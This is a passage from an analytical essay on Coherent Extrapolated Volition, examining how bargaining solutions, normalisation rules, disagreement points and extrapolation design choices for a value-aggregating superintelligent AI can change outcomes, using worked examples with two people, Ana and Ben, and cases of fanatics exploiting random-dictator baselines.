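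*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) studies this problem for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right, with the theories as the bargainers. It considers starting from each bargainer's worst outcome, a lottery over who decides, or something outside the problem, such as doing nothing, and finds no choice uniquely compelling. There is a fact about what will happen if talks between real bargainers fail, but there is no such fact for moral theories or for extrapolated people, who will never actually negotiate.

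### The weights that a bargain implies

Bargaining does not avoid weights altogether. When lotteries are available, any agreement on the Pareto boundary also has the highest weighted total for some set of weights. For the Nash solution, each person's weight is one divided by their gain. From (0, 0), Ana gains 5/9 and Ben 1/2, so Ben's weight is 10/9 of Ana's. From W, they gain 1/3 and 0.3, which gives the same ratio. X and Y tie at this ratio, so the weighted sum would rank every lottery between them equally and could not have selected the bargain.

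When the possible deals form a curve rather than a straight line, the starting point also changes the weights. Suppose Ana and Ben also have to divide some land, and Ben's utility from any efficient division is 1 minus the square of Ana's. From (0, 0), the Nash solution gives Ana 0.58 and Ben 0.67, which implies a multiplier of 0.87 for Ben. If Ben's fallback is 0.4 instead, Ana gets 0.45 and Ben 0.80, and his multiplier rises to 1.12. Using these multipliers to choose between X and Y would lead to X in the first case and Y in the second. Only Ben's fallback differs between the two cases, so the multipliers don't measure how much he cares.

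Fixed weights also depend on people agreeing about the facts. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two players with different beliefs who build a machine to act for both. According to a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an efficient machine must shift priority towards whichever player's beliefs better predict what it observes. If Ana thought rain had a probability of 0.8 and Ben 0.2, a rainy day would multiply Ana's priority relative to Ben's by four. As with Harsanyi's theorem, extrapolation would help by bringing people's beliefs together.

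### One large bargain or many small ones

In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, two theories conflict on two decisions. One theory gives the first decision 19 times as much weight as the second, and the other does the reverse. The example works equally well with two people. If they bargain over both decisions together, each gives way on the one they care less about, and both get a utility of 9 on scales from −10 to 10. If they bargain over each decision separately, the Nash solution is a fair coin toss each time, and each person's expected utility is only 0. A CEV would therefore do best with one bargain about everything, which is impractical for a person but perhaps not for a superintelligent AI.

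The Nash solution also ranks a compromise and a lottery equally if they have the same expected utilities. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split their donations between two causes would be just as happy to toss a coin to decide which cause gets the whole sum. In their 2019 draft, they tentatively preferred adding up normalised utilities, but in the version published in 2024 they call it an open question which approach is better.

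There is some evidence that people like the compromises Nash's rule produces. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked online participants to choose the best of three health proposals affecting three groups. When the largest sum and the largest product pointed to different proposals, participants strongly preferred the one with the largest product. With amounts like those in the study, for example, benefits of 101, 101 and 1 have a larger sum than three benefits of 51 but a much smaller product. However, each scenario gave the benefits in common units, such as dollars or days, and had a fixed starting point. The result supports balanced deals but doesn't show which starting point Ana and Ben should use.

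### A parliament of extrapolated people

Bostrom's parliamentary model, from which Arbital took its equal shares of influence, is also a form of bargaining. Newberry and Ord (2021) worked it out in more detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to a person's confidence in it. The delegates trade votes, suggest new options and look for compromises before voting. They believe an option with 30 per cent of the votes has a 30 per cent chance of winning, but in fact the option with the most votes wins.

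The delegates' mistaken belief protects minorities. If they knew that the option with the most votes would win, a party with 51 per cent of the delegates could ignore everyone else. Because they expect a lottery, even a large majority has a reason to offer a small party something in return for not voting for an option the majority would hate.

Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Forty of her hundred delegates care only about human welfare and favour the pie. The other sixty strongly oppose it, and ten of them also object to the clams. Nobody strongly objects to the curry, so the parliament would probably settle on it, although few delegates rank it first.

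In a CEV, the delegates would represent extrapolated people instead of theories, with one vote each. Separate votes, like separate rescalings, can lead to circular choices, so the parliament might hold just one vote, on what kind of AI should take over from the first. The lottery encourages compromise, but it also sets the disagreement point. A delegate who refuses every offer can still vote for their own favourite and expect it to have some chance of winning, so the disagreement point is a random dictator, the same lottery that Armstrong used to rescale utilities.

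### How 1 per cent could demand almost everything

Random dictators are dangerous when some people want others to suffer. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg (2023) imagines a tiny number of fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else deserves the worst punishment an AI can devise. The fanatics' delegates will vote for that punishment unless offered something better. The other delegates think it has a small chance of happening, and would rather accept a lesser punishment for certain. The lesser punishment can be horrific, as long as the AI can devise something far worse.

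Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added to Arbital in 2023, and gave a simpler version. Suppose 1 per cent of people are trolls who would create a hell for everybody else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as a good world is good. If an empty world is worth 0 to the other 99 per cent, and all of them want the same good world, their expected value from a random dictator is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

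This is slightly worse than nothing, so they would let the trolls use all the world's resources in return for being left alone. Yudkowsky concluded that negotiations should not start from a random dictator, and added that anyone who could not reliably spot this problem was not smart enough to implement CEV.

The −0.01 shows how much the majority would be willing to concede, which may be more than a given solution would make them concede. Suppose there are 99 ordinary people and one troll. The ordinary people's utility is the share of resources used as they wish, or −100 in hell. The troll values hell for the others at 1, and values having all the resources while leaving everyone alone at c. A smaller share is worth proportionally less to him, and he values having no resources at 0. The Nash solution then gives him these shares:

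| Starting point | c = 1 | c = 0.02 | c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets anything | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Random dictator | 2% | 51% | 100% |
| Everyone's worst outcome | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the middle row, the troll gets more the less he cares about anything except hurting people. Cederborg reaches the same conclusion about the parliament in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), that people have more power the more harm they want to inflict. The last row is worse still, because bargaining starts from everyone's worst outcome, which is hell here, though it seemed harmless for Ana and Ben. An ordinary person gains 101 by escaping to a good world and 100 by escaping to an empty one, so giving up all the resources counts as a minor concession in the Nash solution.

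Bostrom had wanted to forbid blackmail between delegates, but he had no full specification of such a rule, as he says in a comment quoted in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*. A ban would probably not stop the trolls anyway, because they would sincerely prefer hell and accept resources as compensation for giving it up, rather than threaten hell to get resources.

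Removing the lottery would transfer their power to majorities. Cederborg's later post describes a case where 51 per cent of people agree about everything and think it would be sort of nice to hurt the other 49 per cent. If the majority always wins, that 51 per cent can hurt the rest, however little they care about doing it.

Adding up utilities does not reliably solve the problem either. The same post imagines Bob, who values only one outcome and considers all the others equally bad. Variance normalisation multiplies his utilities by roughly the square root of the number of outcomes. With 10²⁴ outcomes, the gap between his best and worst utilities would be about 10¹², enough to outweigh eight billion people with ordinary preferences. If everyone else agreed on an alternative, Nash bargaining from each person's worst value would give Bob's outcome a chance of only about one in eight billion.

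Cederborg's remedy is for the AI to consider a preference about Steve only if it expresses concern for his well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI considering it. This would remove the fanatics' wish to hurt him before the bargaining began. It might also remove preferences that most people would want to keep, such as a woman's wish that her attacker stay in prison, because he may not approve of the AI considering it. Somebody would also have to decide which preferences are about whom and what counts as concern.

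### Where the talks could start

The status quo is the most familiar starting point. An AI could establish what everybody has now, and people have made plans that depend on it. Nobody would lose what they have without agreeing to it. But starting there would preserve the results of every past theft, and someone dying of a curable disease would have to accept almost any terms.

A second possibility is the future without the AI. *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (davidad, 2023) proposed a Nash bargain that starts from a random dictator. After Cederborg objected, davidad explained that the dictator would only choose between Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence, meaning changes that make somebody better off and nobody worse off. This excludes hell, and it lets the AI's builders tell everyone that the AI will not leave them worse off than if nobody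 had built it. However, the AI would have to predict an alternative history, and somebody would have to decide whether other people build a different AI in it. If that history ended in disaster for everyone, almost any deal would count as an improvement.

Cederborg argues that in a large population, no possible action would be an improvement for everyone. One person might consider any AI that leaves heretics unpunished worse than no AI, while the heretics object to being punished. Some spiteful people would accept a deal if they gained enough from it. For example, someone who dislikes each cake a neighbour gets as much as he enjoys a cake of his own would still welcome a deal that gave him twelve cakes and ten neighbours one each. But a single person whom no gain would win over could block every deal, and nobody knows whether extrapolation would leave such a person among billions.

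Equal shares would ignore who is rich or strong today. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) suggests something similar for moral uncertainty: each theory receives part of a person's resources, in proportion to how likely that person thinks it is, and then the theories bargain. In a CEV, each person might start with one eight-billionth of the resources and the AI's help in using them. But people with greater needs would get less out of the same share, and some matters, such as whether wild animals should be free from suffering, are hard to divide into shares. The trolls would also get their 1 per cent. On Yudkowsky's numbers, the harm they could do with it is 100 times the good others could do with the same amount, which brings the average back to −0.01. Equal shares therefore need a rule about what people may do with them.

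### Bargaining power

In the discussion of *CEV-inspired models*, one participant objected that simulated bargaining is "biased in favor of rich and powerful people". Another replied that some people are rich because they saved money and let others invest it, and perhaps deserve a return. The answer was that people may also have inherited their wealth, won it in a lottery or stolen it, and their bargaining power does not depend on how they got it.

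The bias arises even without threats or different rules for the rich. Suppose two people can share 100 coins if they agree on how to divide them, and get nothing otherwise. One is so rich that every coin is worth the same to her. The other owns 10 coins, and his utility is the logarithm of what he owns. The Nash solution gives her about 66 coins and him about 34, because the first few coins matter more to him than later ones. Someone who thinks a coin matters more to the poor person would want to give him more than half, but that is an interpersonal comparison, which bargaining was supposed to avoid.

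Extrapolation might weaken some of these advantages. People who were closer to who they wish to be might be less willing to exploit someone's desperation, and many fanatics might lose their hatred, as Fred would. But having fewer trolls may not be enough. If a fraction f of people are trolls and hell is H times as bad as a good world is good, the random dictator is worse than nothing for everyone else when H is greater than (1 − f)/f. With one troll in eight billion people, H would have to exceed about eight billion. A more powerful AI could presumably create worse hells, so safety might depend on extrapolation changing every troll.

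Extrapolated people would also know exactly what each starting point was worth to them. This makes agreement harder for Ana and Ben, because Ana can see that starting from Z guarantees her X, and Ben can see that starting from Y guarantees him Y. They could bargain over where to start, but they would first need a disagreement point for that bargain.

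## Choices hidden in the extrapolation, and who could make them

The process that produces Ana's and Ben's utilities can settle how they compare before anyone sets out to compare them. The designer of the dynamic has to decide whose minds to read, how far to extrapolate them, which improvements to make first, what to do about people who might develop in several ways, and when to set everyone's scale. Each of these decisions can change the winner, even though none looks like a choice of unit.

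The table uses range normalisation throughout, so nobody adjusts a multiplier directly. In each row, the first option gives the original totals, so X wins, and the second makes Y win.

| What the designer decides | One option | X, Y | Another option | X, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose minds count | Only the living | 1.1, 1.0 | Ben's late father as well | 1.2, 2.0 |
| How far to extrapolate | Ten years of thought | 1.1, 1.0 | Twenty years, after which Ana values Y at 0.2 | 1.1, 1.2 |
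| Which change comes first | Knowledge | 1.1, 1.0 | Character, after which Ana values Y at 0.5 | 1.1, 1.5 |
| How to combine possible selves | Average, then rescale | 1.1, 1.0 | Average only | 0.9, 1.2 |
| When to fix the scales | After correcting mistakes | 1.1, 1.0 | Before correcting them | 0.6, 1.0 |

### Who counts

The first row concerns standing, the term Seth Baum uses in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) for who or what has its values included. He argues that anyone who builds an AI to follow society's views must decide on standing, measurement (how to find out what each member values) and aggregation (how to combine the results). He treats CEV as one such design, and finds that work on AI ethics has mostly dealt with measurement.

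A lot depends on whose volition the AI extrapolates. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, and future generations could vastly outnumber everyone alive today. People tend to care less about events the further off they are, so an AI that consults only the living may do little for those who come later. Including everybody is also risky because some people want terrible things. But a designer who wants to exclude them has to define them, and ideas about who is mad or unfit have changed enormously over the centuries.

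Arbital proposes extrapolating everyone now alive, including small children and tribes that have never heard of AI, and nobody else. This line is simple to draw, and omissions can be corrected later. If other mammals or the dead deserve a say, the extrapolated people can decide to give them one. But if other mammals had a say from the start and wanted something monstrous, they might outvote the humans who wanted to reverse the decision to include them.

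Later correction is less reliable when the newcomers would change the result. Suppose Ana and Ben must decide whether to admit Ben's late father, who shared all of Ben's preferences. Admitting him leads to Y and keeping him out leads to X, so they keep him out by 1.1 to 1.0. If he has a say from the start, the three of them keep him in by 2.0 to 1.2. Baum describes this as the issue of "who gets to vote on who gets to vote". For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote because men voted to grant it. Baum concludes that designers cannot simply "let the AI figure it out", because the answer depends on how they set up the process.

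The designer also has to choose how to weight the people who are included. The Arbital reader who listed rival weightings doubted that any was obvious enough for everyone to settle on. Arbital defends equal weight partly as a way to stop people fighting over the AI. The reader replied that the natural way to prevent a fight is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to start one. Equal weight would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator. A well-meaning person who became dictator of the world would have a similar problem, because people could justifiably object whether the dictator divided all resources equally or left everything as it was.

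Equal weight per person also rewards groups that grow. A reader of Armstrong's *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* proposed measuring a group's moral worth by how much it knows about itself, and dividing any knowledge that several groups share. Copying a person would then add no weight until the copies began to have different experiences, so no movement could take over the future just by multiplying. People other than the designers could also influence the result. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024), Baum warns that people could deliberately shift a society's aggregate values to bias the AI systems that follow those values.

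### How far, and in what order

Infants raise a different problem. Yudkowsky observed that nothing in a six-month-old's mind directs it toward becoming an adult human; only its genes and its parents do. Extrapolating an infant strictly from its own psychology might therefore produce a very capable mind that never became human in any ordinary sense. He thought most people would want infants to grow up in the usual way, and left the decision to the extrapolated majority. An infant's extrapolated wants would then depend on what everyone else wants, and the designer would have to specify whether infants have a say in the majority's decision.

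With adults, the designer has to choose where to stop the extrapolation, and the principle of equal treatment doesn't determine where. Ten years of thought might lead Ana to conclusions she would readily accept today, and Ben to ones he would now find incomprehensible. The designer could give both the same number of years, which would take Ben further from his present self, or stop both at the same distance from their present selves, which would give Ana more years.

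The order of CEV's four improvements (in knowledge, speed of thought, character and shared upbringing) also matters. A dynamic could apply them in 24 different orders, even if it completed each one before starting the next.

Suppose Y is the new park, and Ana values it at 0 because she distrusts the company that would build it. She also wishes she were more trusting. If the extrapolation informs her first, she learns that the company has cheated other towns, decides her distrust is justified, and stops wanting to lose it. If it changes her character first, she is already inclined to forgive the cheating when she learns about it, and she values the park at 0.5. She receives the same information and the same offer of self-improvement in both cases.

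Yudkowsky did specify part of the order. The dynamic should find out whether Fred wants a desire included in his volition before working out what that volition wants. For Ana, the result depends on which version of her the dynamic consults, because the present Ana would leave her distrust out and a better-informed Ana would keep it in.

### Several possible selves

The dynamic may also be unable to predict what Ana would become. Suppose she has an 80 per cent chance of becoming someone who values X and Z at 1 and Y and W at 0, and a 20 per cent chance of becoming someone with the opposite values. Her averages are then 0.8 for X and Z and 0.2 for Y and W. If the dynamic uses these averages unchanged, people whose development is hard to predict lose influence. If it rescales them to run from 0 to 1, Ana counts for as much as if her future were certain.

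Averaging itself assumes that both possible selves have scales of the same length. If the second self's numbers were more than four times as large, Y would have the higher average, and Ana would count as wanting it. So the dynamic needs a unit for comparing one possible Ana with another before it can compare either with Ben.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar difficulty for an AI that assists one person over many years. Someone who changes their mind after learning something has better-informed preferences than before. But people's values can also drift, or change because they adopt a new way of life, and then neither the old preferences nor the new ones are better informed. Treating a person as a series of selves leaves open how to weight the past, present and future selves.

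Yudkowsky guessed that people would want CEV to look for something good enough across the whole spread of possibilities, instead of the best outcome for any particular future self. He might therefore not have averaged, but someone still has to decide what is good enough for Ana and what is good enough for Ben.

### A mistake that outlives its correction

The last row of the table requires a fifth outcome, V. Ana values V at −1 because she has heard, wrongly, that it would poison the town's water. Ben hasn't heard the rumour and values V at 0. Once the dynamic corrects her mistake, Ana also values V at 0.

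If the dynamic sets the scales before correcting Ana's mistake, her values run from −1 to 1, twice the length of Ben's range, so range normalisation halves her unit. The correction then raises V to 0 but doesn't restore her unit, so X totals 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and Y wins with 1.0. If the dynamic corrects the mistake first, Ana's values run from 0 to 1 and X wins by 1.1 to 1.0. Ana and Ben each end up with the same beliefs and preferences either way, and V always loses, but whether X or Y wins depends on whether the scales were set while Ana still feared V.

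A much smaller mistake would have the same effect. If Ana puts V at −d, setting the scales first means dividing her utilities by 1 + d, and Y wins whenever d is greater than 1/9.

Correcting first seems clearly better, since Ana should not lose a dispute about the park because she once believed a rumour about the water. This counts against Armstrong's suggestion of finding humanity's coherent volition first and extrapolating it afterwards, at least if finding it means fixing everybody's scale. But correcting first only helps if the dynamic can detect when the correction is finished. Suppose another year of thought would convince Ana that some remote outcome really is as bad as she once believed V to be. Her range would double again, this time for a good reason. The dynamic would then choose X if it set the scales before that year and Y if it set them afterwards.

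Some of the extrapolation may also be impossible to run without deciding how much each person's wishes count. People who grow up together make many decisions together. A dynamic that models this has to assume something about who gives way to whom, and those assumptions will partly determine what people want at the end. CEV is not unusual in this respect. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, find that attempts to align AI with human values tend to rely on combining different people's views, often implicitly.

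### Whether the settings have a correct answer

A defender of CEV could accept all this and reply that each decision has a correct answer, which is whatever best captures what people would ideally want. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this kind of appeal to idealisation in *On the limits of idealized values*. He is drawn to the view that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value, but he worries about what he calls circularity, indeterminacy and passivity. He doubts that idealisation can provide a privileged standard unless the facts about how people would develop turn out to be very convenient.

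According to Carlsmith, a fairly modest version of the view remains, in which people can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and can choose how much authority to give the attitudes of various hypothetical beings, including improved versions of themselves. He does not think this is necessarily a problem. People can't spend their whole lives trying to match the self they would become, so they have to take an active part in creating that self.

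This may be a reasonable position for one person. Ana can decide whether to trust the Ana who learned about the company first or the Ana who became forgiving first. But in a CEV, her decision also affects Ben, who gets Y in one case and X in the other. He can fairly ask for a reason that doesn't depend on which Ana she prefers.

Tan and colleagues make a related demand of anyone who adds up different people's preferences. They accept that some comparisons are easy, such as judging that one person's severe illness matters more than another's inconvenience in wearing a mask. But they argue that even these need "further normative justification", which utility theory alone cannot provide. Each row in the table also seems to need such justification. For example, knowing everything about Ana and Ben doesn't establish whether Ben's father should count.

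Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose replacing part of the extrapolation with a minimum standard of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, which can be tested externally. They describe CEV as "volitional all the way down" because its only criterion for a correct result is what humanity would want, and finding that out requires solving the whole extrapolation problem. Their standard would help with V, since anyone can test the town's water, but not much with X and Y. They leave disputes such as growth against conservation to pluralism because no external benchmark shows that one side is right.

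### Letting extrapolated people choose the method

The main reply to all these criticisms is that the designer doesn't have to get the settings right. Yudkowsky wanted the first dynamic to be only good enough to find out what should replace it. Extrapolated humanity might choose a better dynamic, a constitution, or code that involved no extrapolation. A programmer's choice of range normalisation would then be provisional, and extrapolated humanity could replace it with variance normalisation, or coin tosses, if it preferred.

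Yudkowsky thought it safer to start with a rule that people could later undo. When asked why the AI should not give each individual their own wish, he answered that a collective decision could later introduce a system of separate wishes, but separate wishes could never combine to rewrite the system. This is a good argument against starting from an irreversible rule, but it doesn't help us choose between range and variance normalization, since people could vote to replace either one.

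Yudkowsky also recognised that the process has to start somewhere, and illustrated this with the made-up word "flongy". You can't ask how you would define flongy if you were flongier, because you would need the definition to make yourself flongier. Wisdom avoids this problem because you can first ask how you would define it if you knew more and thought faster, then ask that wiser self to define it again. Choosing a common unit of utility raises the same difficulty. People can't ask how they would compare their utilities if their votes were already weighted by the correct comparison, so they have to start with a provisional comparison and hope that it improves.

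In the comments on *CEV-inspired models*, a participant laid out this hope as a sequence of versions. The first, CEV-0, contains many arbitrary decisions. It answers questions about how CEV-1 should work, such as how to combine people's preferences, whether to go by what people say or what they choose, whether to include animals and people in comas, and what to do about people who change their own preferences to gain an advantage. CEV-1 answers the same questions to produce CEV-2, and so on. The participant thought the sequence might settle on one stable version, go back and forth forever, diverge wildly from anything reasonable, or end in different places depending on CEV-0. Checks on each version might prevent wild divergence, but they could also reflect the designers' own biases.

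As a simple test, suppose CEV-0 must choose between range and variance normalisation for Ana and Ben, using the scales it has already set on the original four outcomes. Ana and Ben know that the range rule leads to X and the variance rule to Y, and they judge each rule only by its outcome. The range rule is therefore worth 1 to Ana and 0.1 to Ben, and the variance rule is worth 0 to Ana and 1 to Ben.

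| CEV-0 | Total for the range rule | Total for the variance rule | CEV-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1.10 | 1.00 | Range |
| Variance | 2.26 | 2.57 | Variance |

Each rule selects itself, and CEV-2 and all later versions will be the same as CEV-0. The same is true of any rule that picks the highest-scoring outcome, as long as the scales stay fixed and people judge methods only by their results. Such a rule already gives its highest score to the outcome it leads to, so no rival method can lead to an outcome it scores higher. A rule that multiplied Ana's utilities by a thousand would also pass this test, so passing it is no evidence that a rule is fair or correct.

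Setting new scales for the choice between the two rules doesn't help, because the rules would then tie, as X and Y did on the Pareto boundary. Another participant in the discussion expected that once a CEV became a utility function, it would generally stay stuck there.

Under some methods, people do vote to switch to another. Suppose 100 people are choosing between a library, a swimming pool and a theatre. Forty want the library most, 35 want the pool, and 25 want the theatre but prefer the pool to the library. If CEV-0 picks the option with the most first choices, the library wins with 40. A run-off between the two leading options would choose the pool by 60 to 40. When people vote on the two methods under CEV-0, the 60 who prefer the pool to the library therefore choose the run-off. The run-off becomes CEV-1, and the same majority then votes to keep it. In this example, the sequence ends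 with the run-off whichever of the two methods comes first, and no step requires information about how strongly anyone feels.

Majority approval can't justify the run-off on its own, even though 60 of the 100 people would call the result an improvement. As Baum explains, a claim that large groups reach better results needs a standard of what is better, and the argument is circular if that standard is just what the group prefers. The 40 library supporters might also point out that they lost both votes to the same people.

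A sequence can also fail to settle for innocent reasons. Suppose CEV-0 lets Ben choose the method, but he would rather leave it to Ana, who would rather leave it to Ben. The decision then passes between them with every new version, so neither ever gets a park.

### When people agree about procedure

The reply is more convincing if people care about how a decision is made as well as who wins. Suppose Ana and Ben both think a coin toss is the fair way to settle their dispute, and each adds 0.6, on their own scale, to the value of any result reached by a toss. A toss between X and Y is then worth 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 to Ana and 0.55 + 0.6 = 1.15 to Ben. Without a toss, the most either could get is 1, so both prefer the toss to getting their own way by some other method.

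Any set of positive weights now gives the same answer, so nobody needs a common unit. CEV-0 could use range, variance or Ben's utilities multiplied by a thousand, and CEV-1 would still be the coin toss. This works only if the sense of fairness is fairly strong, worth more than 0.5 to Ana and more than 0.45 to Ben.

Like any unanimous choice, this one would not show which of them had more at stake. The coin's odds would be the same even if Ben stood to lose ten times as much as Ana.

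Real societies offer some reason to expect agreement of this kind. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, reject the idea that disagreements all come from misunderstanding and would disappear if people discovered what their better selves wanted. They cite CEV as an example of that idea. They think argument cannot remove some disagreements, and that people live together because they share ways of preventing and resolving conflicts. Tan and colleagues similarly expect people to agree much more easily on norms than on a measure for comparing everyone's preferences. They suggest that where no actual agreement exists, an AI could follow norms that people would hypothetically agree on. A CEV might do something very similar if it extrapolated people's views about procedure and left their other disagreements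 alone.

However, people can disagree about fairness as sincerely as about parks. Ana might think a coin toss is fair because it treats everyone alike, while Ben thinks the person with greater needs should have a better chance. If each of them adds 0.6 only for their own favourite procedure, the original problem remains.

Arbital's case for extrapolating everyone relies partly on nobody having seen the results, as with Millikan and Nannikan. Before the results are known, Alice can give other people little reason to follow her extrapolated volition alone, so including everyone is the obvious thing to agree on. Extrapolated people do know the results. Ana knows that the range rule gives her X, and may find the arguments for it more persuasive as a result. The dynamic could hide the results from her while she chose, but the designer would have to decide what to hide, and extrapolation is supposed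 to give people more knowledge. The choice could instead be left to people today, who don't know what any of the rules would lead to, but most of them have never thought about variance normalisation.

### Several endpoints and three tries

Yudkowsky expected the starting point to matter, though he thought different reasonable first dynamics might all lead to much the same place. If they led to different places, each would look best by its own standards. A CEV could survey the possibilities to see whether one obviously stood out. If none did, his response was "Whatever", as long as people ended up in what he called a Nice Place to Live. He accepted that handing decisions over to humanity "is still a decision", and that the programmers' choices might have an enormous effect on the future, but he thought a bird chirping outside their window might have one too.

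Programmers who can see the results of an extrapolation might prefer one to another, so Yudkowsky wanted to limit how often they could try again if the first CEV turned out badly. He suggested at least three tries, which he equated with 1.6 bits of influence over the future (choosing freely among three options takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of information). He thought programmers should be extremely reluctant to look through sixteen, and he regarded searching for a result that suited oneself as gerrymandering.

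Three tries would be plenty for somebody who wanted to favour Ben, because choosing between X and Y takes only one bit, and every row of the table has one setting that gives X and another that gives Y. Arbital objects to repeated attempts for a different reason. If a project needed a dozen tries to define CEV, the definition that finally passed would probably still have flaws that nobody had noticed.

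Programmers could have even less influence if they never saw the results. Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the outcome and could only approve or stop it. But a judge who secretly preferred another outcome could reject this one and hope that the next attempt turned out differently.

Arbital tries to remove this temptation in a proposal that gives the veto to an extrapolation of the people who contributed to the project. They may judge only whether everyone else's CEV is too horrible to allow, and the procedure deletes any thought of getting something better by refusing. If they refuse, the procedure moves to a second version, which leaves out the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would disregard everyone else if they had the power. The contributors also need weights, and Arbital suggests a mixture of how much each person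 did, how much one could reasonably have expected them to achieve, and how much they did relative to what they could have done. The designers would have to choose that mixture too.

To test fairness, Yudkowsky imagined advising somebody with opposite values. He asked what he would tell terrorists who were building a superintelligence and honestly wanted not to ruin the future, and then tried to follow the same advice. Advisers can't ask for special treatment by name, because he would delete their names before reading the advice. This rules out "do whatever Ana wants" but not "use range normalisation", which Ana could recommend to a stranger without mentioning that she benefits.

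A choice can be fair even if it is arbitrary. Nothing about Ana and Ben makes heads the right result of a coin toss, but both can accept it if neither could influence the coin. Similarly, a designer could draw one of several normalisation rules from a hat before finding out what each rule leads to. If the hat contained only range and variance, X and Y would have equal chances. But if it contained all six rules that were compared on the original four outcomes, Y would have twice the chance of X, since four of them lead to Y and two lead to X. The selection of rules for the hat can therefore still favour somebody, so whoever makes it must also not know which rules help whom.

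If the draw is honest, Ana and Ben both have good reason to accept the result. It still isn't computable in the sense that matters here, because an equally fair designer who knew just as much about Ana and Ben might draw a different rule. Yudkowsky's "whatever" would be a reasonable answer if every endpoint were good enough for everyone. But X puts Ben only a tenth of the way from his worst outcome to his best, and Y leaves Ana at her worst, so each of them may want to know who decides what counts as a nice place to live.
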